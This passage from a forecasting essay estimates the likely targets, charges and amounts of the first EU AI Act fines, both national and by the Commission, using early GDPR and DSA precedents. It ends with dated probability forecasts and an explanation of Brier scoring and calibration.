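| Failure to answer the authority, or missing paperwork | Procedural | 10% |
| Scraping of facial images | Substantive | 5% |
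| Substantive duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Substantive | 5% |

The figure for procedural violations is low because most of the Act's paperwork duties concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet. Early GDPR decisions also rarely cited a failure to cooperate with the authority.

### Small firms and public bodies

The first national fine will most likely go to a small or medium-sized firm. Of the 15 early GDPR fines in the earlier table, seven went to small or unnamed firms, four to large companies, two to public bodies (a hospital and a school) and two to private individuals. The AI Act does not cover private, non-professional use, so most of the individuals' share moves to the other groups. The forecast is 55% for a small or medium-sized firm, 25% for a larger one, 15% for a public body and 5% for an individual.

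Public bodies may be investigated more often than that 15% suggests. In November two Danish public authorities faced questions about how their use of AI affected data protection and their employees' rights, according to Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026). A month later the Danish data protection authority turned its attention to companies and public bodies that unintentionally use personal data in publicly available AI tools. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) reports that many of them had reported data breaches.

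If an employee pastes patients' records into a public chatbot, the case may never fall under the AI Act, because it is a data protection problem. A public body that does breach the AI Act may not be fined, and is more likely to be ordered to stop using the system. Ruohonen and Hjerppe note that Finland exempts its public sector from GDPR fines, and the AI Act likewise lets each country decide how far to fine public bodies.

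### The size of a national fine

Small early GDPR fines are the best guide to the size of a national AI Act fine. Hilliard found a median fine of €3,200 in 2018 and €11,380 in 2019, and most of the fines that Ruohonen and Hjerppe studied fell between about €400 and €163,000. But the first known GDPR fine, €400,000 against a Portuguese hospital, was more than 100 times the 2018 median.

The AI Act's caps for smaller firms also keep the fine down. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000 (7%) for a prohibited practice and €60,000 (3%) for a missing disclosure.

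A reasonable central estimate for the first national AI Act fine is €20,000. This is above the GDPR medians because prices have risen since 2019 and most of the practices likely to be fined are ones the Act bans outright. Ten of the 15 early GDPR fines (67%) were under €100,000, which suggests about a 70% chance that the first AI Act fine will be too.

### The size of a Commission fine

The share of turnover that earlier fines took is a better basis for estimating a fine on a company with billions in sales, because the median of small GDPR fines is not useful at that scale. France's €50 million fine against Google in 2019 was 0.052% of the company's turnover of about €96 billion. For a provider with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same share would be $26 million.

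This method ignores the different legal maximums. The provider could be fined at most 3% of its turnover, which is $1.5 billion, whereas the maximum was 4% for Google and 10% for Apple and Meta. A second method is to apply the same share of the maximum as in each earlier case. The table shows the results of both methods, with euros converted at about $1.15. It uses the parent companies' sales for Temu and AliExpress, and omits X because X publishes no accounts.

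| Fine | Annual sales | Share of sales | Share of legal maximum | Same share of $50 billion | Same share of the $1.5 billion maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019: €50 million | €96 billion | 0.05% | 1.3% | $26 million | $20 million |
| Apple, 2025: €500 million | $391 billion | 0.15% | 1.5% | $74 million | $22 million |
| Meta, 2025: €200 million | $165 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% | $70 million | $21 million |
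| Temu, 2026: €200 million | $54 billion | 0.43% | 7.1% | $213 million | $106 million |
| AliExpress, 2026: €550 million | $137 billion | 0.46% | 7.7% | $230 million | $115 million |
| Google, 2026: €890 million | $403 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% | $127 million | $38 million |

The three fines from 2019 and 2025 were all between 1.3% and 1.5% of the legal maximum, although two authorities imposed them under different laws. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. The Temu and AliExpress fines were about five times as large a share of the maximum. They are more relevant here because both concerned poor risk assessment, the most likely charge against OpenAI and Anthropic. Temu's parent is also about the same size as the provider in this example.

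With the earlier weights for the DSA, the DMA and GDPR cases outside the one-stop shop, an estimate based on the share of sales gives a fine of about $150 million, and one based on the share of the maximum fine gives about $75 million. A central estimate for a substantive fine is therefore $100 million, or about 7% of the maximum.

A procedural fine would be much smaller. Twitter's fine of about $500,000 was roughly 0.014% of its $3.5 billion in sales. The same share of $50 billion in sales would be $7 million. If the fine were instead the same share of the legal maximum as Twitter's was, it would be about $11 million.

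If half of substantive and transparency fines and 95% of procedural fines are below $100 million, and the first Commission fine has a 30% chance of being procedural, the chance that it is below $100 million is 70% × 50% + 30% × 95%, or about 64%.

The provider's growth adds uncertainty, because the maximum fine depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision. If revenue doubles from $25 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine doubles too.

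#### What would be left after an appeal

The company would probably appeal, and the amount could change years later. About 95% of Google's Android fine survived, but a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's GDPR fine. The dispute over the research exemption makes annulment more likely than usual. If there were a 50% chance that the courts uphold the fine in full, a 20% chance that they halve it and a 30% chance that they annul it, a $100 million fine would be worth $60 million on average. The forecasts below are for the fine the authority first imposes, because an appeal could delay the final figure into the 2030s.

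### Dated forecasts

These are the author's estimates as of 6 December 2026. They follow the earlier rules for coding cases and for what counts as proof. Every forecast except the one about a purely procedural fine is conditional, so it lapses if the event it describes has not happened by the date given.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
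| The Commission's first formal proceedings name OpenAI or Anthropic | If opened by 31 December 2027 | 85% | October requests; Bloomberg's report | No case by spring 2027, or a serious incident at another company |
| The Commission's first formal proceedings allege poor risk assessment or security | If opened by 31 December 2027 | 85% | The Commission's questions so far | An official statement that the research exemption applies |
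| The Commission fines a company for procedural breaches alone | 31 December 2028 | 8% | A 27% chance of any fine by then, and 30% of first fines procedural | Proof that a company misled the Commission |
| The Commission's first fine goes to OpenAI or Anthropic | If imposed by 31 December 2029 | 75% | They have a head start on other companies | Binding commitments that end both cases |
| The Commission's first fine is mainly substantive | If imposed by 31 December 2029 | 60% | Nearly all comparable fines were | Preliminary findings without a charge on risk or security |
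| The Commission's first fine is mainly procedural | If imposed by 31 December 2029 | 30% | The exemption may defeat the other charges | Preliminary findings on risk assessment |
| The Commission's first fine is below €100 million | If imposed by 31 December 2029 | 65% | Past shares of turnover and of the maximum | Evidence that the company acted on purpose |
| The Commission's first fine is above €500 million | If imposed by 31 December 2029 | 5% | It would be over a third of the maximum for a $50 billion company | Much higher revenue, or much larger DSA fines |
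| The first reported national fine is for a prohibited practice | If imposed by 31 December 2028 | 60% | These bans have applied longest | A national campaign on labelling |
| The first reported national fine is for a missing disclosure or label | If imposed by 31 December 2028 | 25% | Easy to see, but also easy to fix | Large numbers of complaints about chatbots or deepfakes |
| The first reported national fine hits a small or medium-sized firm | If imposed by 31 December 2028 | 55% | Early GDPR fines | An authority that announces checks on large employers |
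| The first reported national fine hits a public body | If imposed by 31 December 2028 | 15% | Some countries do not fine public bodies | A scandal over AI in welfare or policing |
| The first reported national fine is below €100,000 | If imposed by 31 December 2028 | 70% | Early GDPR fines; low caps for small firms | A first case against a large company |

Preliminary findings would be the most useful new evidence about the Commission's first fine.

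### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a probability was to what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

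Two of the earlier forecasts about timing are a 67% chance that the Commission opens formal proceedings by 31 January 2027 and a 45% chance of a national fine by 6 December 2027. Suppose the Commission opens a case in time but no national authority imposes a fine by the December date.

- Commission case: (0.67 − 1)² = 0.109
- National fine: (0.45 − 0)² = 0.203
- Average: 0.156

If the opposite happened on both questions, the scores would be 0.449 and 0.303, averaging 0.376, which is worse than saying 50% each time.

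Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes that a substantive first fine has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for saying it is certain.

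The first case alone cannot show whether the forecasts are calibrated. Calibration means that, across many forecasts, about 60% of the events given a 60% chance happen. If the Commission's first fine is procedural, the 60% forecast will score badly, but even when such forecasts are calibrated, the event fails to happen about four times in ten.

Even ten forecasts are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, but the true chance of each is 50%. At least seven would happen about 17% of the time, making the forecaster look well calibrated by luck. With 50 such events, at least 35 would happen less than 1% of the time.

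The table's 13 forecasts amount to fewer than 13 independent tests because most of the Commission forecasts depend on the same case. A ruling on the research exemption could make several of them right or wrong together. A better test would add many questions whose answers depend less on each other. For example, a forecaster could separately estimate the probability that authorities in each of the 27 member states will announce an AI Act fine by the end of 2028, and that each company that received an August request will face proceedings. Those questions would give more than 50 results, and the forecaster could compare the probabilities with the outcomes long before the courts had finished with the first fine.
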